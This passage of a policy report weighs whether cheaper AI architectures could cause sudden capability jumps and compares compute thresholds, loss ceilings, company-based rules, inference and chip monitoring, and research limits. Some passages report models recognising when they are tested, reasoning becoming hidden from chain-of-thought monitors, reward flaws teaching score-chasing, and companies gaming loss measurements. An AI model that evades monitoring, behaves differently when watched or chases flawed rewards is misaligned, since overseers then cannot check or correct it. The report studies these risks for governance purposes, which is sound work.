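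Such a regime would be very intrusive. Barnett thinks governments would need to restrict some research to hold back AI progress for more than a few months, and they might have to track researchers and interview them regularly. Watching researchers would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves. AI already does a growing share of it at the leading companies, so this part of the plan may be the first to fail.

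Barnett recommends acting early because nobody knows where the points of no return are. On its own, that argument could justify almost any restriction at any time. For now, Barnett proposes milder measures: tracking existing chips, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, developing ways to monitor chips, requiring developers to report on their models' capabilities, and starting talks between the US and China. Most of these would be useful even to a government that never wanted a halt, and none depends on choosing the right FLOP threshold.

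## Could a more efficient design cause a sudden jump?

The waiting times calculated for compute thresholds assume that efficiency improves by a similar factor every year. A design that cut the compute for a given ability a thousandfold in one step would deliver several years of expected improvement at once. Regulators, evaluators and rival developers would then have to react to abilities they had expected to arrive gradually.

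AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, measures a jump by the years of earlier progress it delivers:

size of jump in years = (new value − value the old trend predicted) / old yearly rate

If a score had been rising by 5 points a year and a new model scored 40 points above the trend, the jump would equal eight years of progress. AI Impacts concentrated on jumps of at least ten years, and it found ten events that each advanced some measure by more than 100 years. The first nuclear weapons equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in explosive power per kilogram. Jumps are rarer than this list suggests, because AI Impacts looked for cases where people suspected one. It also examined AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and found no jump of ten years or more in error rates.

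The answer depends on the measure, since OpenAI's 2026 models look like a jump of several years on one and like ordinary progress on another.

### The argument in four premises

People who expect cheaper AI to bring a jump reason roughly like this:

1. A machine could match human intelligence with far less compute than current models use.
2. Someone could find the design that does so in one step, or in a few quick ones.
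3. The design would run on chips that already exist, so nobody would have to wait for new data centres.
4. Outsiders wouldn't see it coming.

A jump that is both sudden and surprising needs all four conditions. If intelligence is possible with little compute but researchers approach it through hundreds of small improvements, progress may be very fast and still predictable from the trend. If the design needs a new kind of chip, its effects will come only after years of manufacturing.

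### What the brain shows about cheap intelligence

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, a fiftieth of what one B200 draws, and uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in 30 years. Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take ten thousand B200s 23 days and use about 5.5 million kilowatt-hours, a thousand times as much. The brain also learns from less material. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 330 million in 30 years, while DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Pro knows far more facts than any person, so the two didn't learn the same thing, but it still trained on about 100,000 tokens for every word the person took in.

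Much of the brain's thrift may come from its hardware, which keeps memory and computation in the same place, and no new algorithm can give a GPU that. What matters for existing chips is how many operations would do the brain's work. Joseph Carlsmith estimated this in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. One of his methods multiplies three rough quantities:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections × 0.1 to 1 spikes a second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second

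He compared this with other methods, such as scaling up the computation needed to imitate the retina and calculating how many operations the brain's energy could physically support. He judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is enough, and put the chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

The table applies these figures to 30 years of life and to a cluster of ten thousand B200s at the 21.5% utilisation that Marin reached.

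| FLOP a second to match a brain | FLOP over 30 years | Compared with V4-Pro's pretraining | Brains the cluster could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 9.5 × 10²¹ | a thousandth | 480,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 9.5 × 10²³ | a tenth | 4,800 |
| 10¹⁷ | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | 10 times | 48 |
| 10²¹ | 9.5 × 10²⁹ | 100,000 times | none |

This range is wide enough to support almost any view about how much room for improvement remains. At 10¹³ there is room for a thousandfold gain over V4-Pro, and at 10¹⁷ there is none. Magic's smaller model took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, so developers already train models with less compute than a brain uses in 30 years at Carlsmith's central estimate. Those models still can't do everything a person can. If his estimate is right, closing that gap requires a better method.

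Carlsmith also assumed that the right software exists, and he warned that creating it might be very hard. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to develop the brain's software. What evolution produced has to fit in the genome, which holds about 750 megabytes. That is far too little to store what an adult knows, but plenty for a very good way of learning. Memory is another obstacle. The brain has more than 100 trillion connections, and at one byte each they would fill the memory of about 520 B200s, even if they needed very little arithmetic.

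### One discovery or many small ones

The best-known recent argument that a single discovery could cause a sudden jump is Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom*, a pair of essays from 2025. ("Foom" is slang for an extremely rapid rise in an AI's abilities.) Byrnes expects language models to fall short of human-level intelligence and a different, more brain-like kind of AI to reach it. His main evidence is that people do mathematics, write software and fly to the Moon with brains that evolved before any of these existed. He infers that the cortex must run a general learning method, which he thinks is fairly simple. Once someone finds it, he expects that getting from a version that looks irrelevant to one that outperforms people at everything will take very little work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. He also expects the method to need so little compute that a small group could get there first.

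The record of language models looks very different. Magic attributes its fifty-fold gain to tens of changes, and Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements to the transformer overlap. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) explained 88% of the differences between their models' test scores by adding the effect of the recipe to the effect of the text, so improving one did not require a breakthrough in the other. Mixture of experts took more than thirty years to reach its present form.

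Byrnes can reply that all this concerns improvements to one kind of system and is weak evidence about replacing it. His low estimate of how much language models have gained from better learning algorithms fits his view that the big gains lie elsewhere. The closest historical example of a replacement is the move from LSTMs to transformers. If methods normally improve threefold a year, the 8- to 29-fold gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured equal two to three years of progress. Their extrapolated 352-fold gain equals just over five years, but it built up as budgets grew rather than arriving in a single step. At the same rate, a ten-year jump from training methods alone would require a 59,000-fold gain, which is more than Ho and colleagues' estimate for the whole period from 2012 to 2023.

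One replacement is a tiny sample, and most researchers now work on language models, so their failure to find a simple alternative is weak evidence that none exists. Still, existing brain-inspired designs are small or have so far gained little from being brain-like. A simple method that goes from unimpressive to superhuman in a few person-years would be unlike anything in this record. That could happen, but the burden of evidence is on those who expect it.

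The closest thing to a jump in measured ability came from training models to reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each predicted later models. On three of the measures, the best description was two straight lines, with a one-off jump between ordinary and reasoning models and a slope two to three times steeper afterwards. Those three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, which gives models only five tries to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before reasoning models.

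Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch AI's capability index. They came out 11 months apart. The index had previously been rising by about 8 points a year, so o3 landed about 15 points above trend, equal to a little under two years of progress at the earlier rate. The gain came largely from reinforcement learning and from models spending more computation on each answer, so it can hardly be credited to a cheaper architecture.

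The jump also didn't reach every developer at once. In November 2026 a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous AI writer's running page, pointed out that OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's didn't do so until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same amount. If both speed-ups came from reasoning, as the comment suggests, Anthropic took about a year to catch up with a method that was publicly known to exist.

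### Working out the overhang

A compute overhang exists when developers already own hardware that a better method could turn into ability at once. If training compute grows by a factor g each year, a method that multiplies efficiency by G on the same cluster is worth

years of growth = ln G / ln g

Frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, so g is 4. A tenfold gain therefore equals ln 10 / ln 4, or 1.7 years of growth. The next table also gives the result for two other cases. In the first, growth slows to a doubling each year, perhaps because chips or electricity run short, so g is 2. In the second, the comparison includes the ordinary threefold yearly improvement in methods, so g is 12.

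| Efficiency gain | Compute doubles yearly (g = 2) | Compute grows fourfold (g = 4) | Compute and methods together (g = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.6 years | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 50-fold | 5.6 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000-fold | 10 | 5.0 | 2.8 |

Progress is already so fast, at fourfold growth a year, that a single method would have to be about a million times more efficient to cause a ten-year jump. The required gain is this large partly because jumps are measured in years of progress. Even a jump of 1.7 years could do a lot of harm, because safety testers work on a timescale of months.

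The overhang also takes time to use. With a tenfold better method, a developer that normally trains for three months could repeat its last run in nine days, but to get the full benefit it would need to test the method on smaller models and then train for another three months. The gain can also be smaller on real chips. Scattered zeros barely speed up a GPU, and Marin got only about half of its theoretical speed-up. Larger claims for neuromorphic designs depend on chips that nobody has in quantity. The premise about existing hardware therefore holds best for changes that suit GPUs, such as better training text, optimisers and mixture-of-experts layers, which have tended to arrive in small steps.

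Davidson argues that methods that help mainly in large runs make it less likely that AI systems could keep accelerating their own improvement on a fixed stock of chips, though he thinks the effect is small. A small team is also less likely to discover such a method, because its tests would be at a scale where the method looked useless. But a large developer might discover several such methods at once when it scaled up.

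Rules can create an overhang too. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider what happens if companies agree to stop at a certain pretraining loss but keep doing research, so that better methods accumulate unused. Someone may leak or steal those methods, and a company that breaks the agreement, or waits for it to loosen, could quickly return to near the old trend. Moving chips away from research creates a similar overhang, because a company can move them back. Larsen and colleagues still favour slowing down, because an overhang does net harm only if the harm from the later burst outweighs the benefit of the delay, and some limits may never be lifted, or may be lifted gradually.

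### What outsiders can see

Companies have reasons to keep quiet about efficiency. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the company hesitated before publishing its pretraining results because they give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. The public only learned in November 2026, from this post, that OpenAI's base models had been improving much faster since about February.

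Even outsiders whom a company invites in may be unable to share what they find. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where the redactions mattered.

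A company could probably hide a better recipe for months. The results are harder to hide once it sells the model, and people notice the chips, power and staff that a large training run takes. Informal talk about OpenAI's 2026 models was public well before the numbers were.

### Thirteen models and a bend in the curve

Pachocki published the log-perplexity (the same as pretraining loss) of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on the same text, which came from its own code and was kept out of training. Cotra and Denain of METR fitted two straight lines to the losses. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

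At a loss of 0.70, the model gives the correct next token a typical (geometric mean) probability of 50%. Lowering the loss by 0.156 multiplies that probability by 1.17, while lowering it by 0.022 multiplies it by only 1.02.

Nine months at the new rate would lower the loss by 0.117, compared with 0.017 on the old trend. By AI Impacts' formula, that puts OpenAI about four and a half years ahead of its earlier progress. A gain of several years at once would count as a discontinuity in the looser sense, but this one is spread over a series of models, so it is better described as a change in slope than a jump. The ratio of 7.1 between the slopes is also uncertain. It ranges from about four to ten depending on how METR fits the lines, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. OpenAI's newest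 internal model appears on the chart, but METR left it out of the fit.

We can't tell from the record whether OpenAI found a better method or spent more. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would do much to settle the question. Under the usual scaling laws, steady growth in compute should bring smaller and smaller falls in loss, so Cotra and Denain's result is hard to explain by that growth alone.

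### Delayed research, faulty measurement or AI doing the work

The most mundane explanation comes from gw (2026), a user of the online forum LessWrong, who argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the backlog. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and the largest runs are thought to take three or four, so there was time for a few overlapping scale-ups on hardware that OpenAI had not been using fully. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation.

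gw's explanation fits the flat part of the curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little in loss and that the improvement starts with GPT-5.3. Averaged over the whole period since GPT-3.5, loss fell by roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the old trend instead of seven times. Anthropic's curve also supports the explanation. Its loss fell faster in 2026 too, but the change is less clear, partly, METR suggests, because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. If gw is right, the drop in OpenAI's loss came from a compute overhang and not from a single brilliant design.

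Mowshowitz also reports that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out text is small. Loss per token also depends on how the model splits text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 800 units. If its tokeniser splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, the loss per token is 0.80. An equally good model whose tokeniser produces 1,200 tokens scores 0.67. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) gives this as the reason Anthropic's models, which use many more tokens per word, look better than OpenAI's on raw loss per token.

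OpenAI's change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o can't have caused a drop in 2026, but it could have made the old trend look too flat and the bend too sharp. The newer tokeniser has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce fewer tokens, which would raise the loss per token and could hide some real progress in 2024. Training on more code could have caused the drop, because a model that saw more code would predict OpenAI's code better without being better at everything else. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training text as one of the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains.

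A more worrying explanation is that AI now does enough of the research to speed it up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) draws on METR's study of Anthropic to argue this. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The company has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who had not seen the redacted parts, thinks it already has. In a comment, nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic sped up because large-scale reinforcement learning arrived there a year later than at OpenAI.

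Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI labour speeds up research by a factor of about two. He concludes that a shortage of compute for experiments hasn't held progress back yet, but could later. Doubling research speed can't by itself turn 0.022 into 0.156. It could account for much of the gap between 0.022 and the long-run average of 0.05, or add to a backlog that OpenAI was releasing anyway. AI may help most by improving training text. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's remark that past gains from text look like the sort automated researchers could find by trial and error.

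These causes can operate together, and delayed research probably explains the most. It accounts for the timing, the long flat stretch and Anthropic's gentler bend. It doesn't explain why Anthropic sped up at all, so AI-aided research may also have contributed. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the fall came from architecture.

### Why the capability indices show no break

Two indices that combine many tests, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no change in the pace of progress in early 2026. METR researchers would have expected one, since predicting text well is probably connected with at least some aspects of intelligence. In a note of 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich propose that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens. A model that uses a long chain of reasoning well can score higher even when its base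 model has hardly improved. The indices let models write as much as they like, so they reflect improvements in both the base model and its use of output tokens.

On this account, OpenAI's gains in 2024 and 2025 came mostly from longer and better reasoning, as with GPT-4o and o3, while its gains in 2026 came more from pretraining. If one source slows while the other speeds up, total progress can stay on a straight line. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the same split at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning raised capability scores a lot but barely changed the loss. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on this second stage of training.

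METR describes its notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its research reports, and this explanation remains a hypothesis. If it is right, the indices should bend upwards in any year when reasoning and pretraining both improve quickly, and the smooth record so far does not rule that out.

A simpler possibility is that the indices don't register improvement well at the top. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A test that the best models nearly max out can't show a jump, even if one occurred.

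### Less warning, older tests and more followers

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer with 10²⁴ FLOP is three years behind a leader with 10²⁷. If a method that cuts compute needs by a factor of 50, the gain Magic reports, is published immediately, the smaller developer can reach the leader's original level in ln 20 / ln 10, or 1.3 years. If the leader keeps the method secret, it can move 50 times further ahead in effective compute, and the smaller developer needs 4.7 years to reach the leader's new level. The effect of a jump on safety therefore depends a good deal on who has the method. Secrecy gives the leader more time to prepare for new abilities before they spread, but it also concentrates them in one company that outsiders can't easily check.

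Safety testing tends to assume gradual change. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for fresh tests whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, and a fifty-fold gain would amount to nearly three fourfold increases at once. Testers also have to know what to look for. In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects transformative new abilities once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and says "we may not be testing for them today". Pachocki also expects models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them.

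A new architecture could remove safeguards that depend on the old one. Developers now look for bad intentions partly by reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. This monitoring would not work on a much more capable system that skipped the written steps, as Pathway's small BDH-CQ does on sudokus, even if that system had needed very little compute. The problem would be most severe with Byrnes's brain-like AI, because most alignment research since 2022 has been about language models.

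More groups could also follow, because a method may fit in a few pages and copying it wouldn't show up in chip sales. If 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is enough to match a brain, and if someone knew how to train a machine as efficiently as a person learns, a thousand B200s at 40% utilisation could do the equivalent of 30 years of learning in about 12 days. Many companies could rent a cluster of that size. The second assumption is a big one, and developers with the most chips for experiments would be more likely to find such a method first. But once the method spread, a government that relied on giant data centres for warning would be monitoring the wrong sites.

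## Limits based on something other than compute

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that led the field, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and many took far less. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed this in December, according to a Chinese technology news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above that threshold, even if it did nothing to slow its research. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to discuss limits that aren't based on FLOP.

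### A common ceiling on pretraining loss

When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures in November 2026, he proposed that developers agree on a level of pretraining loss, perhaps combined with other measurements, and commit not to go below it until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone, which Davidmanheim quotes, is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Once developers reached the milestone, they would agree on a lower loss level and a new milestone.

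In his September essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) had explained why he wants that milestone. As pretraining improves, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so OpenAI's main method of checking them is becoming less reliable. Loss is also a practical measure because it sums up broad ability in one number, still shows progress after models reach top scores on ordinary tests, and is available before reinforcement learning starts.

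A more efficient architecture weakens a compute threshold but not a loss ceiling. On Gundlach and colleagues' curve for transformers, a 50-fold efficiency gain under a fixed FLOP limit would shrink the removable part of the loss by a factor of 50^0.093, or about 1.4. Under a loss ceiling, the developer would reach the ceiling with a fiftieth of the compute and have to stop there. The exponent comes from small models, so the 1.4 is only illustrative. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who for this reason considers loss a much better guide than compute alone, though not necessarily the right measure for a limit.

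Larsen and colleagues list four weaknesses that Pachocki himself named. Loss is hard to compare between companies, has no direct link to any particular danger, does not reflect progress made after pretraining, and has no known lower limit.

### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan shares the aim of preventing AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. He finds loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be, but objects to using loss alone as the limit.

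Loss can't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have matching losses but different abilities, and Kaplan also points to GPT-4.5. It has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 on Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's capability index, against o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had raised the wider problem almost two years earlier, when companies were starting to get their gains from reasoning at the time of use.

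Sparse attention widens this gap because it saves far more compute in generating long answers than in pretraining. A company at the ceiling could use the saved compute for reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. That AI could then help build smarter ones despite the ceiling.

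A ceiling would also give developers a reason to make their loss look worse. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several ways to do it: changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding extra training objectives, replacing next-token prediction with text diffusion (in which a model refines a whole passage over several rounds), or letting the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. None of these necessarily weakens the finished model, and customers don't pay for a low loss. By contrast, to look weaker on tests of the finished model, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie.

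Larsen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and minus the logarithm of zero is infinite, so the model has an infinite loss on any text with a Z in it, even though it could be extremely capable. Auditors could probably catch tricks like this by reading the training code, or by training the model a little more to restore what the company had suppressed. Honest design changes are harder to judge. Larsen and colleagues aren't sure what should count as gaming when a developer trains a model to predict several tokens ahead, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro already has a module for that.

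Kaplan expects a ceiling to change what companies report and also to push them towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flaw in one environment's rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He also compares four Claude models that went through post-training together. Their scores for misaligned behaviour in an automated audit, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest.

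The result rests on only four models, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved better. Kaplan concedes Pachocki's point about hidden reasoning, since OpenAI found that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls. But he expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor. Neither company has published anything that settles which danger is greater.

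### Whose tokens and whose text

Companies would also have to agree on how to measure loss. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own test text and units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, gives this as one reason to reject a limit based on loss, because perplexity changes with the tokeniser, vocabulary and test data even when the models are equally capable.

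The tokeniser is the easier part, since a score in bits per byte, like Magic's, doesn't depend on it. When Davidmanheim complained about tokenisers, OpenAI employees quickly replied that adjusting for them isn't hard.

The choice of text matters more, because a model's lead can vary widely from one kind of text to another. Magic's gain over DeepSeek-V4-Pro differed about sixfold between subjects. A small, efficient model trained mostly on code might look harmless on a test made of news articles. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build one dataset for all companies. It would have to be broad, because a developer that wanted a higher loss could leave a whole kind of text out of its training.

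### Testing the finished model

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements of the fully trained model. He would measure its general ability with a score such as Epoch AI's index and test whether it can evade the systems that monitor it. He would also track how much AI is speeding up AI research and how much of that work people still oversee. Outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's would check models that a company uses internally but hasn't released. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting such evaluators.

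The tests would fit with a proposal from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described in another Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Under the proposal, a company would wait for some time after training a frontier model before using it to develop stronger AI, which would give evaluators time to work.

These tests work the same way whether a model was trained with 10²³ or 10²⁷ FLOP. They also capture gains from reinforcement learning and, if testers allow long answers, from more efficient text generation. O'Shei likewise wants developers to test in isolated environments whether an agent completes tasks and stays within its permissions, since loss can't predict what the agent will do with access to other software.

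Pachocki makes the best case against relying on ordinary tests: models soon reach the top scores, the tests miss abilities nobody has foreseen, and the results mean less as models learn to recognise the tests. Evaluators can also test only the models they know about, at companies that give them access. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects to any limit on how capable a model may be, because companies would keep finding better methods while it was in place. He prefers caps on compute for AI research, or delays before companies use new models.

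### Rules for companies instead of models

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for entity-based regulation. Under their proposal, legal duties would apply to companies based on their size, measured for example by spending on AI research and development, rather than to models based on their FLOP count. A large company such as Anthropic would remain covered however little compute its models needed because of more efficient architectures, and the rules would also cover its internal research and unreleased models.

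American lawmakers have so far added company size to compute thresholds rather than replacing them. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply revenue and spending tests in addition to the 10²⁶ threshold. These tests reduce the number of companies with the heaviest duties but don't bring in any company below the threshold.

Company size is a poor signal when a small company has the better method. Magic put the cost of its smaller training run at about half a million dollars, one two-thousandth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion in spending over three years. Developing the method surely cost Magic much more, but anyone who copied it could avoid most of that expense. In Barnett's extreme case, where one consumer graphics card can train a dangerous model, company-based rules would fail as thoroughly as compute thresholds.

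### Monitoring models in use

A model trained with little compute still needs hardware to run on. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use and found that the technology for 15 of them is in production at a major provider. He also found that none of the compute thresholds he surveyed imposes any duty on inference. In his illustration, a model that makes many attempts might need only 10²⁴ FLOP of training to reach an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP in a model that answers in one pass.

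Lennart Heim and colleagues made the main argument for this kind of monitoring when they proposed that cloud companies act as intermediaries for governments. These companies can identify customers, keep records and cut off access, much as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules. Ansari thinks the idea can be extended from training to inference, although providers would have to sort through many small automated requests instead of a few very large jobs.

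Ansari makes clear that having the technology in production is an easy standard to meet. His ratings apply only when the provider cooperates and users have low or medium skill. He judged no mechanism adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove its built-in safeguards, although controls on the provider's platform may survive. A second rater checked seven of the 20 ratings, agreed with five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Monitoring individual queries also intrudes on users' privacy far more than recording a training run does.

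Ansari treats open-weight models and consumer hardware as a gap in coverage. He cites Alexander's argument that highly capable open-weight models make control through a few chokepoints partly obsolete. The size of the gap depends partly on which resources an architecture saves. Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic but not memory, so most people will use the largest ones through a provider. A design that also saved memory, as sparse weights might, could run on a private machine, where no provider could monitor its use.

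### Meters in clouds and chips

Governments could also collect information from the hardware. Cloud companies already keep records for billing, including chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw, and Ansari rates these records as usable now in his companion paper on hardware. Classifiers working from such data have distinguished AI training from other jobs with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but only where nobody was trying to hide the training. Accuracy falls when a developer spreads a run over several providers, which methods like DiLoCo make practical.

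A chip that counted its own operations would make evasion harder. In a design by James Petrie, about 10,000 small circuits spread across the chip each hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 400 million of the 80 billion on an H100, or half of one per cent. Another design uses a single guard processor in a sealed enclosure, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. H100s already contain operation counters, but engineers built them for debugging, and users can reach them through the chip's firmware.

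Nobody has built a working prototype of a secure meter. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have one, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If training methods improve only threefold a year, the compute needed for a given ability will fall about 400-fold in the shorter of those periods. Even a perfect meter would then enforce a limit that had lost most of its effect. Ansari lists algorithmic efficiency among the main threats to this approach.

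He argues that treaty inspectors only need chips that reveal tampering, even if a determined state could break any lock. He takes this standard from nuclear inspections. It makes the engineering easier but doesn't address efficiency.

### Restricting the research that makes training cheaper

All the measures so far leave developers free to look for cheaper methods. A milder way to restrict that search is through companies' computing budgets. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company log every job on its chips, have outsiders audit the log, and publish, perhaps every two weeks, how much compute went to "capabilities" work, which includes experiments that improve algorithms and data. In their example, the share of compute spent on this work falls from about two thirds to a fifth, and most of the freed compute goes to serving customers. They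 estimate that strong audits could hold the error in the published figures to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that the accounts have to come first because companies could otherwise evade nearly any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in a post also titled *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. They think that is probably too little.

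The approach assumes that better methods take a lot of compute to find. Pachocki gives this some support in his essay, observing that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go with access to compute. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) accordingly treats work that uses little compute as negligible. Barnett's study of pretraining innovations suggests that this underestimates such work, because a team with eight H100s could have developed about half of the innovations.

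New sparse architectures are easier to catch in this way than most other improvements, but only at small companies. At 40% utilisation, repeating the experiments behind DeepSeekMoE would occupy eight B200s for more than six months. A company with a thousand B200s could repeat them in a day and a half, and an auditor might easily mistake that for routine work.

MIRI's proposed treaty would restrict research into better AI methods. Barnett's reason is that such methods let developers train dangerous models within any fixed training limit, and nobody can make researchers forget the methods once they know them. Larsen and colleagues also want to limit pretraining research, so that companies under a loss ceiling don't build up an overhang of unused methods.

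Enforcement would be very hard. Inspectors can count chips, but a new method may exist only in a few people's heads and a few pages of notes. Officials would have to decide whether work on optimisers, data cleaning or faster chip code is forbidden. Westover and Sheffield, writing about AI companies, would rather restrict some harmless work than leave useful work unrestricted. A law that applied that principle to universities would restrict a good deal of ordinary computer science.

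The objection from scientific freedom is that the state would forbid people to study general questions about learning and publish the answers. American precedents suggest such bans are hard to sustain. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which its author had pieced together from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after others published similar material. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption code, and an appeals panel sided with him in 1999. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules.

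A ban on publication is hard to justify to anyone who doesn't share MIRI's view of the danger. Defenders can cite the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment anyone produces it. But weapons design is a narrow subject with few civilian uses, while cheaper training also saves electricity and lets university groups train models they couldn't otherwise afford. Audited limits on large experiments are easier to defend because auditors would check chips rather than ideas, but such limits would miss discoveries that need little compute. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has yet worked out what slowing AI would mean in practice, and warns that policymakers may otherwise adopt a flawed version.

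### A ten-day run on 256 chips

Suppose a start-up copies a recipe like Magic's and uses 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model that predicts text about as well as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base version. On 256 rented B200s at 40% utilisation, the run would take ten days, and the chips would draw about a quarter of a megawatt. President Biden's revoked executive order also covered large clusters, but only those with a capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second, about 170 times the capacity of this cluster.

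| Measure | What outsiders could learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds of 10²⁴ FLOP or more | nothing | never |
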